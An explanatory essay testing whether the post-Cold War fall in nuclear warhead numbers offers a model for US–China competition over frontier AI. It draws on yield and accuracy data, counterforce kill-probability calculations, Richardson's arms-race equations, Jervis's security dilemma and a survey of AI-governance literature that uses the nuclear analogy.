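# Nuclear Arms Reductions and the Race to Build Frontier AI: What the Comparison Shows

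## The comparison and the terms it needs

The United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons against each other during the Cold War, and from the late 1980s Washington and Moscow got rid of most of them. The Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* puts their combined total at about 60,000 warheads in 1986 and about 8,000 in 2018. Today companies in the United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence while their governments watch closely, and people often explain this competition by comparing it to the nuclear arms race.

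One hopeful reading of the nuclear record goes like this. The superpowers ended up with fewer but more powerful weapons, and that solved the race. So competition over AI may settle down in the same way, once the systems are powerful enough. The reading bundles together three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- a fact: the arsenals now hold fewer weapons, and each weapon is more powerful;
- a cause: this change is what ended the race;
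- a transfer: competition over AI will follow the same path, or governments should steer it there.

No named author appears to defend all three. The parts turn up separately, often in the work of people who reject the rest.

The number of nuclear weapons fell, but the claim that they grew more powerful is doubtful. The average yield (explosive energy) of US weapons peaked in 1957, according to the Arms Control Association's *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?*, and MPR News' *Fact check* (2017) judged the US arsenal smaller and less powerful than at its Cold War peak "by virtually any measure".

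The cause resembles an argument in the theory of the nuclear revolution, which dominated academic thinking about nuclear politics from the 1980s. Green sets out the theory in *The Revolution that Failed* before attacking it. It holds that once both sides have large arsenals that are safe from surprise attack, neither can win a nuclear war. More weapons then bring no advantage, and the military reason for racing disappears. The theory depends on the arsenals being safe, but it does not require either side to reduce them or give bigger bombs a special role.

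Green objects that the superpowers do not seem to have believed the theory. In the second half of the Cold War, the United States bought weapons for destroying Soviet missiles in their hardened silos and planned for a long nuclear war. Defenders of the theory reply that military organisations and hawkish politicians captured policy. Green thinks the nuclear balance was more delicate than the theory implies, so some of the competition made strategic sense. Others explain the end of the race without the theory. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) credits long campaigns by coalitions of scientists and other advocates. In GZERO Media's *How the nuclear arms race went high tech*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer doubts that the race ended, because the powers moved on to a race in technology as their stockpiles shrank.

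An article from the Lowy Institute argues that nuclear weapons themselves helped make war irrational, but that in a winner-takes-all contest over AI, more chips and bigger models only hasten the crash. The historian Niall Ferguson also uses the nuclear race as a warning, because its dangers did not go away on their own.

### Warheads and second strikes

A warhead is the part of a missile or bomb that explodes. A state's stockpile is all the warheads it holds for possible use, while its deployed warheads are those already on missiles or at bomber bases. The difference matters in warhead counts because a state can cut its deployed warheads without shrinking its stockpile by moving them into storage.

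A second strike is retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. The idea owes much to Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). Wohlstetter complained that Western governments were confusing deterrence with matching the enemy's weapons. He discussed an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who thought ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand warheads. Rovere assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets, but Wohlstetter put a bomber's chance of surviving the opening attack on the order of one in a million, even if the ten were kept at separate sites in very strong shelters.

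Survival is also only one of six hurdles on his list. A retaliatory force must:

- operate affordably and without accidents in peacetime;
- survive the attack;
- receive a decision to fire;
- reach enemy territory;
- get past the air defences;
- destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A handful of very powerful weapons may deter nobody, which is a problem for any argument that a rivalry is safe because its weapons are few and powerful.

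Two sides both have a second-strike capability when neither can prevent retaliation by striking first. Drawing on the political scientists Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser, the essay *Variable MADness* reserves "mutually assured destruction" (MAD) for a stronger condition, in which the retaliation would be big enough to destroy both societies. Jervis and Glaser thought of MAD as a fact about the two arsenals, so it can hold even if a government dislikes it and plans against it.

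### Frontier models and the people who build them

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Developers set the weights through training, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust them repeatedly using huge quantities of text and other data. The computing power this takes is called compute. Once training ends, anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file.

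Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defines them partly by their danger, as highly capable models whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. The debate also often involves two more advanced, hypothetical systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have roughly human-level abilities in all areas, and superintelligence would far exceed human abilities.

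Governments built the atomic bomb, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. The count is three years old and covers far more than frontier models, but the gap is large. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can similarly decide alone to release a model that might harm millions of people. The harm from a model would come later and less directly, through whoever misused it.

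### Arms race and security dilemma

Two families live on the same road. One worries about crashes and buys a heavy SUV. This makes that family safer but the neighbours less safe, because their small hatchback would come off worse in a collision. So the neighbours buy an SUV too. Although neither family meant any harm, both have spent a lot of money and neither has gained any protection against the other.

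This is a security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. If the families keep buying bigger cars, each at least partly because the other did, they are in an arms race. An arms race can also start without a security dilemma, for example when a driver enjoys forcing others off the road and has no fear that reassurance could calm. A family may buy a bigger car because it has had a third child, so two families buying bigger cars are not necessarily in a race. And a seat belt protects its wearer without threatening anyone, so some spending on safety does not provoke a response.

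Whether competition over AI deserves the name "arms race" is a matter of dispute, mainly because AI has so many uses besides weapons.

### Who draws the comparison, and for what

People who want opposite things from AI policy use the same nuclear history. Some want the United States to reach advanced AI first. Gibbons cites the 2024 report of a US congressional commission on China, which called for a programme to do this like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports that his department later announced on X that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that the United States would win.

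Others want restraint. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites for signs of diversion to weapons, as a model for governing AI. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) uses nuclear history to argue against this view, contending that Moscow cheated on nuclear arms control and that Beijing would cheat on limits to AI.

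The scholarly literature is calmer. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, surveyed it by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports. She screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. She sorts the 43 that qualified by the problem they address.

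- Early development. These works look at the 1930s and 1940s, when scientists could see the bomb coming. Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy would not hold rivals back for long, so AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope of a quiet interval later.
- International security and strategy. One proposal here is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an adaptation of MAD in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.
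- International institutions and agreements. The IAEA is the favourite model and also the favourite target. Many authors doubt that inspectors could track software as they track uranium.
- Domestic safety regulation. Researchers borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations, for example the principle that an operator must show its risks to be below a set threshold.

Among the 43 works, Hatz describes none that presents the falling warhead numbers as proof that a race settles by itself. The closest is Boudreaux and colleagues' argument about the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping that spread. They do not expect a similar basis for agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what stability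 in AI would mean.

Her main finding is that authors use the comparison in three ways, none of which requires AI to be much like a bomb. They borrow concepts from it. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combine the security dilemma with the economics of patent races, and find that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it leads developers to release immature systems sooner. Authors also draw warnings from cases such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Finally, they widen the range of policies that people will discuss by pointing out that governments once seriously considered handing the bomb to an international body.

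This seems right, but her selection rules bias the result, since a sceptic who found nothing to learn from nuclear history would have been unlikely to make it into the sample. Some of the authors she reviews add that there has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it to see what caused what.

### What the critics have right

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue against the analogy on three grounds. First, AI has uses across the economy. Second, it has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them. Third, AI's strategic value increases by degrees, so a somewhat better model is somewhat more useful, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. They accept that superintelligence might change this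 last point by giving its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

Klyman and Piliero see more similarities, since both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs. The difference they stress is that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system can help design a medicine or a neurotoxin. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, from the Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen, argues, however, that those nuclear lines were not inherent in the technology. States argued over them for decades, and most proliferation crises were about where they lay.

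Hatz replies to such critics that differences can be instructive, because if an IAEA for AI would fail, it is useful to know why. That is a fair defence of borrowing concepts and warnings, but not of making forecasts. The argument that AI competition will settle down because nuclear competition did holds only if the same mechanism operates in both, so each difference on the critics' lists matters. One entry in Klyman and Piliero's table is especially damaging to that argument. They write that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has advantages that "don't plateau". If they are right, there may be no level of AI capability at which a state has enough.

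### Three tests

A state can reduce its arsenal with or without a change in its incentives. It may hold fewer weapons because it no longer gains from having more. It may also have run short of money, signed a treaty or found a better route to the same advantage, and in those cases the rivalry can come back. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that when New START expired in February 2026, it left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. For AI, the matching question is whether a company or government already near the front would still gain from pulling further ahead.

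Wohlstetter asked whether either side could disarm the other, which cannot be determined from a count of weapons. In AI, the question becomes whether a leader could use its lead to leave rivals unable to respond, and whether rivals could cripple the leader's project before that happened.

One question for the comparison is whether each side can check that the other is keeping to a limit. In 1949, British and American weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. A Modern War Institute essay that recounts the episode says there will probably be no equivalent of those filters to detect the arrival of superintelligence.

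## Fewer warheads, smaller yields, better aim

The United States got rid of most of its warheads, and its average weapon also lost most of its explosive power. Nearly all of that loss in power came while the arsenal was still growing. These detailed American records don't support the claim behind the hopeful reading, that the superpowers traded many weak weapons for a few strong ones.

### Warheads and megatons

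The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the number of American weapons for each year from 1945 to 1961, and their total yield for each year up to 1994. *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after the warheads, gives later warhead counts. Dividing total yield by the number of weapons gives the mean yield per weapon.

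| Year | Weapons | Total yield (megatons) | Mean yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 32 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3,200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,100 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 490 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 | 410 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 5,619 | 230 |
| 1989 | 22,217 | 4,743 | 210 |
| 1993 | 11,511 | 2,647 | 230 |

The average yield of nuclear weapons had stopped growing by 1957, when hydrogen bombs had pushed it to about 3.2 megatons. Comparing modern warheads only with the Hiroshima bomb hides this, because a typical weapon of 1993 was still more than ten times as powerful as the first bombs.

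The most abrupt change came between 1960 and 1961, when the stockpile grew by 3,591 weapons but lost almost half its megatonnage. The Department of Energy counts 1,571 retirements for 1961, so the retired weapons must have averaged at least 6 megatons each.

The US warhead stockpile kept growing until 1967, ten years after the mean yield peaked. It then fell by 88%, to 3,748 warheads in September 2023 (TWZ, *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed*, 2024). That count excludes about 2,000 retired warheads that were waiting to be dismantled. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates a stockpile of about 3,700 for February 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that about 1,700 of these were deployed.

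One short period does fit the slogan of fewer but more powerful weapons. From 1989 to 1993, the number of warheads fell by 48% and total yield by 44%, so the average yield rose slightly. The most likely reason is that the United States was scrapping short-range weapons, many of which had small yields, much faster than long-range ones. Removing small weapons raises the average even if nobody builds a more powerful bomb.

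The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) describes the same long decline in the average yield of American weapons, from a peak above 1 megaton to just above 200 kilotons. Its Soviet figures are much less certain because they are estimates on which sources often disagree. The report puts total Soviet megatonnage considerably higher than American megatonnage late in the Cold War, but the Soviet Union also had more warheads, so its average weapon wasn't necessarily more powerful. If the two countries together had about 60,000 warheads in 1986, and NNSA is right that 23,317 were American, then roughly 37,000 were Soviet. A decline in average yield is therefore well established for the United States but unproven for the Soviet Union.

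The fall in megatonnage also exaggerates how much destructive power the United States gave up. The radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of yield, and the area grows with the square of the radius. A 1-megaton bomb has eight times the yield of a 125-kiloton bomb but flattens only four times the area, so eight of the smaller bombs, well spread out, would flatten twice as much as the large one.

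### Aim as a substitute for yield

Weapons did become more powerful for counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities. Missing by a few hundred metres makes little difference against a city, but a missile silo is a reinforced tube in the ground that can survive a very large explosion unless the explosion is close. Engineers express a silo's hardness as the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi).

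A warhead's lethal radius is the greatest distance at which its explosion still destroys a given target. This radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so doubling it takes eight times the yield. Destroying the target also depends on aim, which is measured by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. A smaller CEP means a more accurate missile.

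Analysts combine yield (Y) and accuracy in a measure of a warhead's power against hard targets:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

K is also called counter military potential. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, ranks it among the most sophisticated measures that analysts can calculate from the weapons alone, without considering how a war would unfold. Halving the CEP quadruples K. Achieving the same increase with a bigger bomb would require eight times the yield, because 8^(2/3) is 4.

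The probability that one warhead destroys its target depends on the lethal radius (LR) and the CEP:

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When the two distances are equal, the exponent is 1 and the probability is one half, by the definition of CEP. For a target of given hardness, the exponent is K multiplied by a constant. The formula assumes that the warhead works and that misses scatter evenly around the target in a bell-shaped pattern.

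Suppose a country has 100 silos and an enemy fires one warhead at each. Every warhead works and has a lethal radius of 200 metres. If the CEP is also 200 metres, about 50 silos survive. If the CEP is 100 metres, the exponent is 4 and only about 6 survive. The table compares this improvement in accuracy with the alternatives.

| CEP | Yield | Warheads per silo | Silos surviving out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
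| 200 m | original | 1 | 50 |
| 200 m | original | 2 | 25 |
| 200 m | original | 4 | 6 |
| 200 m | 8 times original | 1 | 6 |
| 100 m | original | 1 | 6 |
| 100 m | one eighth of original | 1 | 50 |

Doubling warhead accuracy improves a country's ability to destroy an enemy's missiles as much as multiplying warhead yield by eight or the number of warheads by four. A country can therefore become a greater threat to those missiles while moving to fewer, less powerful warheads.

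Real warheads sometimes fail. If one in ten malfunctions, the accurate attack leaves about 16 silos intact instead of 6. Sending a second warhead to each silo reduces that to about 2, provided the failures are independent. An attacker with good aim therefore worries mainly about reliability, and the obvious remedy is to use spare warheads.

### Hardening, hiding and having plenty

States have three main ways to protect nuclear weapons from attack. They can harden them, usually by putting missiles in silos, hide them on submarines or mobile trucks, or own more than an enemy could destroy. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argued that new technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article for International Security, they add that arms cuts have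 weakened the protection that came from large numbers.

They tested the value of hardening with unclassified models of an American strike, comparing the missiles of 1985 with modern ones. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, restates the calculation for the Minuteman III, a land-based missile, assuming a 335-kiloton warhead and a Russian silo that can withstand 3,000 psi. In 1985 the missile's CEP was 183 metres, and two warheads had about a 79% chance of destroying the silo. With a CEP of about 120 metres, the chance is about 96%. If the two warheads succeed or fail independently, each one's chance rose from about 54% to 80%.

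Submarine-launched missiles improved far more. Lieber and Press put the chance that one such warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% by 2017. The gain came from better missile guidance and more accurate measurement of the submarine's position. In 1985 these missiles could threaten cities but were of little use for disarming an enemy, because they could not threaten fields of silos as they can now.

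Accuracy also reduces what strategists call fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects another heading for the same target. Fratricide limited planners to two missile warheads per silo. As Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*, Lieber and Press reason that modern warheads may fail in flight, but those that arrive will not miss. The first warhead therefore either destroys the silo, making the second unnecessary, or fails on the way, leaving no explosion to interfere with the second. So the attacker can assign three or more warheads to each silo in case some malfunction.

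Lieber and Press think an attacker could plausibly eliminate 200 silos. At the 1985 success rate, two Minuteman warheads per silo would leave about 42 of them intact. At the modern rate, two would leave about 8, and a third warhead per silo would reduce that to one or two. That last reduction depends heavily on warheads failing independently. If a whole class of missiles shares a fault, the third warhead will probably fail for the same reason as the first two.

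Better aim lets an attacker use smaller bombs too. Press says that American missiles have roughly halved their CEP twice since 1985, so that a warhead with about one sixty-fourth of the old yield would be equally effective against a silo. This looks like an overstatement, because his own figures go from 183 metres to an effective 60, a threefold improvement that implies about one twenty-eighth of the yield. That is still an enormous reduction. Smaller yields also mean that some attackers could explode their weapons in the air instead of at ground level, where the blast throws up radioactive fallout. A leader who would never order the older kind of disarming strike might be tempted by one that kills fewer civilians.

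Lieber and Press think that a wider range of sensors is making missiles harder to hide, though they accept that finding mobile ones is still a major challenge. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, long-endurance drones and sensors that it can leave on the ground. It also has far more computing power to sort through the results, and increasingly uses AI to help. To illustrate the change, Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network such sensors could cover.

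Arms cuts also make a disarming strike easier. A strike that destroys 96% of its targets would leave 40 weapons out of 1,000 but only 4 out of 100, and the attacker would need only a tenth as many warheads to hit the smaller arsenal. Lieber and Press conclude that cuts and growing accuracy are dangerous together, and they advise the United States not to reduce its arsenal further and to improve its counterforce weapons.

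One objection is that if both sides make cuts, the attacker also has fewer warheads. Lieber and Press answer that agreements on nuclear weapons leave out the conventional missiles, missile defences, anti-submarine forces and cyber weapons that also threaten a nuclear arsenal. This is partly right, but their earlier paper, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), suggests a limit. It rejected the idea that conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones for attacking a nuclear arsenal. It pointed out that the largest conventional bomb needs a direct hit and explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, against roughly 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear weapon. Press expects conventional strikes to take over much of this role in the near future, but until then, cuts to the attacker's nuclear arsenal still protect the defender to some extent.

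### A better fuze

One of the biggest recent gains came from a new fuze, the device that triggers the explosion, rather than from a larger bomb or a more accurate missile. The fuze was fitted to the W76, the most numerous warhead in the American stockpile. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) worked out its effect in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*.

The navy carries the W76, a warhead with a yield of about 100 kilotons, on Trident II missiles aboard submarines. To destroy a silo, the warhead must explode within a roughly dome-shaped space above it. The old fuze triggered the explosion at a fixed height, so a warhead on a slightly long path could fly through the dome and explode too far away on the other side.

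The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude while it is still 60 to 80 kilometres up, before the air has slowed it much. If the warhead is higher than planned, it will overshoot, so the fuze detonates it earlier, inside the dome. Planners can also aim about one CEP beyond the silo. Warheads that would have fallen short then land closer to the silo, and those that would overshoot explode above it.

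Trident II has a CEP of about 100 metres, meaning that half its warheads land within that distance of the target. The warhead's lethal radius against a silo that can withstand 10,000 psi is about the same, so a warhead with the old fuze has about a 50% chance of destroying the silo. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the new fuze raises this to 86%. Firing three of the old warheads at the silo would give about an 87.5% chance, which explains their claim that the fuze roughly tripled the force's killing power. With the new fuze, the chance rises to 99% against a target that can withstand only 2,000 psi, which they think describes almost all hardened Russian targets.

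Press instead describes the fuze as equivalent to a 40% improvement in accuracy, from about 100 metres to 60. The two accounts agree, because the kill formula gives a kill probability of about 85% for a lethal radius of 100 metres and a CEP of 60 metres.

Before the new fuze, only about 20% of American submarine warheads could threaten hard targets. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 all of them could. Russia then had 136 missiles in silos. Aiming two W76 warheads at each silo would take 272, just over half of the 506 that the United States had deployed. If every warhead worked and had their estimated 86% chance of destroying a silo, two or three silos would survive.

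The official megatonnage figures stop in 1994, but their inventory can be used to estimate yields in 2017. They list 506 deployed W76 warheads at 100 kilotons, 384 larger submarine warheads at 455 kilotons, and about 400 Minuteman warheads at about 300 kilotons. The mean yield of these missile warheads, which excludes bomber weapons, is about 270 kilotons, or about a quarter of the mean for the whole stockpile in 1960.

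The direction of change is much better established than any particular percentage, because the inputs to all these calculations are uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues give the Minuteman III a CEP of about 160 metres, whereas Press uses about 120. If a warhead has a 90% chance of success at 120 metres, the formula gives it only about 73% at 160. Estimates of silo hardness also vary, from 2,000 to 10,000 psi.

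The two groups draw opposite lessons from similar technical findings. Lieber and Press want the United States to strengthen its ability to destroy enemy weapons, partly to protect itself if deterrence fails during a conventional war. Kristensen and colleagues think this ability makes accidental war more likely, because Russian planners will fear a surprise attack and keep their missiles ready to launch at short notice.

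### What could survive

Destroying every silo would not disarm Russia. Kristensen and colleagues thought Russia could realistically have 400 to 500 warheads at sea on submarines. Lieber and Press reply that submarines are not inherently safe, since at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Ludvik finds their case about silos persuasive but is more doubtful about submarines. Secrecy about modern submarines forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War evidence, which does not show how vulnerable submarines are today.

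He has a similar reservation about mobile missiles. Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that their results for North Korea do not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Kristensen and colleagues describe a cruder way to attack Russian launchers hidden in forests, which is to set fire to some 8,000 square miles of woodland with 125 Minuteman warheads. Such an attack would be nothing like the low-casualty strike that accuracy is supposed to make possible.

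A defender can also fire its missiles before the attack lands, so that the incoming warheads hit empty silos. The kill formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes the target stays in place. Leitenberg criticised paper calculations on these grounds in 1985, adding that nobody knew how reliable or accurate missiles would be when a country launched huge numbers of them at once. But launching on warning is dangerous. Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Russia had 15 minutes or less of warning, about half as much as America, because it relied on ground radar and had no working satellites to detect launches. In 1995 Russia's warning system reacted to a single research rocket from Norway whose path looked like a Trident missile's.

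Over a longer period, defenders can rebuild their advantage, as the Soviet Union did. Leitenberg quotes Henry Kissinger's recollection that in 1962 the Soviet Union had only 60 or 70 truly strategic weapons, against about 2,000 for the United States. By the mid-1970s, Leitenberg argues, the United States had lost much of its ability to destroy Soviet forces. The Soviet Union had by then built many more missiles, put several warheads on each and hardened its silos. Lieber and Press accept that powerful countries can still protect their arsenals if they make the effort, but expect weaker ones to struggle. So technology may not give an attacker a permanent advantage, but the Soviet Union restored the balance through a major arms build-up.

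More recent research casts doubt on whether the United States could get far ahead. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a set of articles on whether small satellites, machine learning, cyber weapons and quantum technologies will let major powers undermine each other's ability to retaliate. Together the articles suggest that American prospects for limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining".

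Even if a first strike seemed likely to succeed, a leader who ordered it would be risking the country's survival. Analysts argued about this during the Cold War. Paul Nitze feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most of America's land-based missiles with a small part of its own force. He thought an American president would then hesitate to retaliate, because the remaining Soviet warheads could destroy American cities, and that Moscow could exploit this fear in a crisis without launching a missile. Richard Garwin, McGeorge Bundy and others thought that such an attack would fail, and that in any case no Soviet leader could count on an American president doing nothing.

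Garwin and Bundy seem to be right about a deliberate attack in peacetime. A few surviving warheads could destroy a few cities, and it is hard to think of a gain worth that risk. Kristensen and colleagues, though alarmed by the fuze, "cannot foresee" a competent and properly informed president ordering a surprise first strike on Russia or China. Ludvik adds that several great powers have considered disarming a small nuclear state in a crisis, but none has done it. These arguments are weaker during a war, when a leader may expect the enemy to use nuclear weapons anyway and see a first strike as the less terrible option.

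Governments have also been unwilling to rely on their enemies' caution. Press notes that many academics think even a vulnerable arsenal deters well, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. Nearly every nuclear-armed state has rejected that view and sought weapons it could be confident would survive an attack. China was the exception for decades, keeping a vulnerable arsenal that it said was sufficient, but it has since begun to build a force that could reliably retaliate.

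## How matching drives a nuclear arms race, and when it need not

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American officials argued over whether to rush to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, known as the "super". *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes the case for a crash programme: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

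This is the matching argument, the claim that a state must build what its rival builds because falling behind is worse than the danger both will share. It has four premises:

1. The rival may build the weapon whatever we do.
2. If the rival has it and we don't, the rival can destroy or coerce us.
3. Only having the weapon ourselves would prevent that.
4. We can't rely on an agreement that neither side will build it.

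The argument works even if the rival isn't hostile, because the possibility that it might be is alarming enough. A government can also accept that both countries would be safer without the weapon and still conclude that it must build one.

Opponents of the crash programme thought America's margin of safety was so large that the country could let the Soviet Union take the lead for a while. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, the American government promised to match or outdo Soviet technology and sped up its bomber and missile programmes. Wohlstetter, who thought governments were confusing deterrence with matching, objected to this response.

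The argument is older than nuclear weapons. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain an advantage over Russia. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a lot of money but would be no less secure. The author therefore favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, and Jervis points out that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

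How much this omission matters depends on what the two sides want. If both like mutual restraint best, each builds only because it fears that the other will. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, and reassurance can solve it, although peaceful leaders can't bind their successors. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to be the only one with the weapon, and building is the better choice whatever the other does. Restraint can then survive only if the two expect to keep dealing with each other, so that cheating now would hurt the cheater later.

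### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began trying to describe the causes of war mathematically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what became of his best-known attempt. It describes two countries, A and B, with levels of arms x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

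The left-hand sides are the rates at which A and B add to their arms. The other letters stand for three pressures:

- **Reaction (k and l).** The more arms the rival has, the faster a country builds.
- **Fatigue (a and b).** The more arms a country already has, the more they cost it, and the slower it builds.
- **Grievance (g and h).** A country with a grudge or an ambition builds even if its rival has no arms at all.

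The build-up stops when both rates are zero. Solving the two equations for that point gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl).

With positive grievances, the two countries settle at these levels if ab is greater than kl. This is because the ratio k/a is how much A eventually adds for each extra unit that B holds, and l/b is the corresponding ratio for B. If the product of the two ratios is less than 1, which is the same condition, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the build-up levels off. If the product is 1 or more, the build-up never stops.

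Suppose k and l are 1, a and b are 2, and g and h are 10. Then ab is 4, kl is 1, and each country settles at 30/3 = 10 units of arms.

Suppose they sign a treaty and cut their stocks to 2 units each, but the treaty lapses. Each country feels a pressure of 2 from its rival's arms and 10 from its grievance, and a drag of 4 from its own arms, so it starts building at a rate of 8. After one unit of time it has about 7 units of arms, and after three it has 9.6. Both countries climb back to 10 because the cut changed none of the coefficients. The table shows what happens if something else changes.

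| Change | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Both stocks cut to 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Both grievances fall to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both stop reacting (k = l = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Only A stops reacting (k = 0) | 5 | 7.5 |
| Both react more strongly (k = l = 1.5) | 20 | 20 |
| Both react much more strongly (k = l = 3) | never | never |

If A alone stops reacting, B also ends up with fewer arms than before, because it has less to react to. But A is now permanently behind, with 5 units to B's 7.5. The equations can't show whether A can accept that gap, which is the main question about matching.

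Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair would be stable alone. In the example, adding a third country with the same coefficients doubles the pressure on each country from its rivals' arms. If the three start with equal arms, this pressure exactly cancels the fatigue term, and each adds 10 units per period forever.

### What the equations leave out

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They contain no strategy, no forecasts and no decision to go to war. The fatigue term is a crude substitute for a budget. It is also unclear whether x and y measure military spending, the number of warheads or something else, such as the accuracy of missiles. Someone who counted only warheads would think a race was over while both sides were still making their missiles more accurate.

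Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the model allows, and he took this as evidence for the model. But spending would follow the same curve in a country whose own arms industry was pushing it up, even if that country was not reacting to a rival.

Most surveys of the research, including one that Smith co-wrote in 2007, find limited evidence that any stable pair of Richardson equations describes real military spending. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. That would make sense if nuclear weapons reduce the need to match a rival, though it is only one case.

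So the model is better for illustration than for forecasting.

### When a rival's arms are less alarming

Jervis argues that states react strongly to each other at some times and weakly at others because the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions.

Whether matching drives an arms race depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose A spends an extra $100 million on forces that could attack B. If defence is cheap, B might restore its security for $50 million. Even if this alarms A a little, A can answer with $25 million, and the responses soon become trivial. If defence is expensive, B might need $150 million, A might answer with $225 million, and the spending has no natural stopping point. In Richardson's terms, an advantage for defence makes the reaction coefficients small.

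The other condition is whether weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. Forts can't be used to invade, so a state that builds only forts protects itself without frightening its neighbours. It also gets a warning if a neighbour starts to buy tanks and heavy artillery. Few weapons are as clear-cut as forts. Egypt, for example, relied on anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973.

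Jervis combines the two conditions into four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Severe dilemma; arms races likely | Milder dilemma; both sides can probably be secure |
| Weapons look different | No dilemma, but aggression may pay | Safest case |

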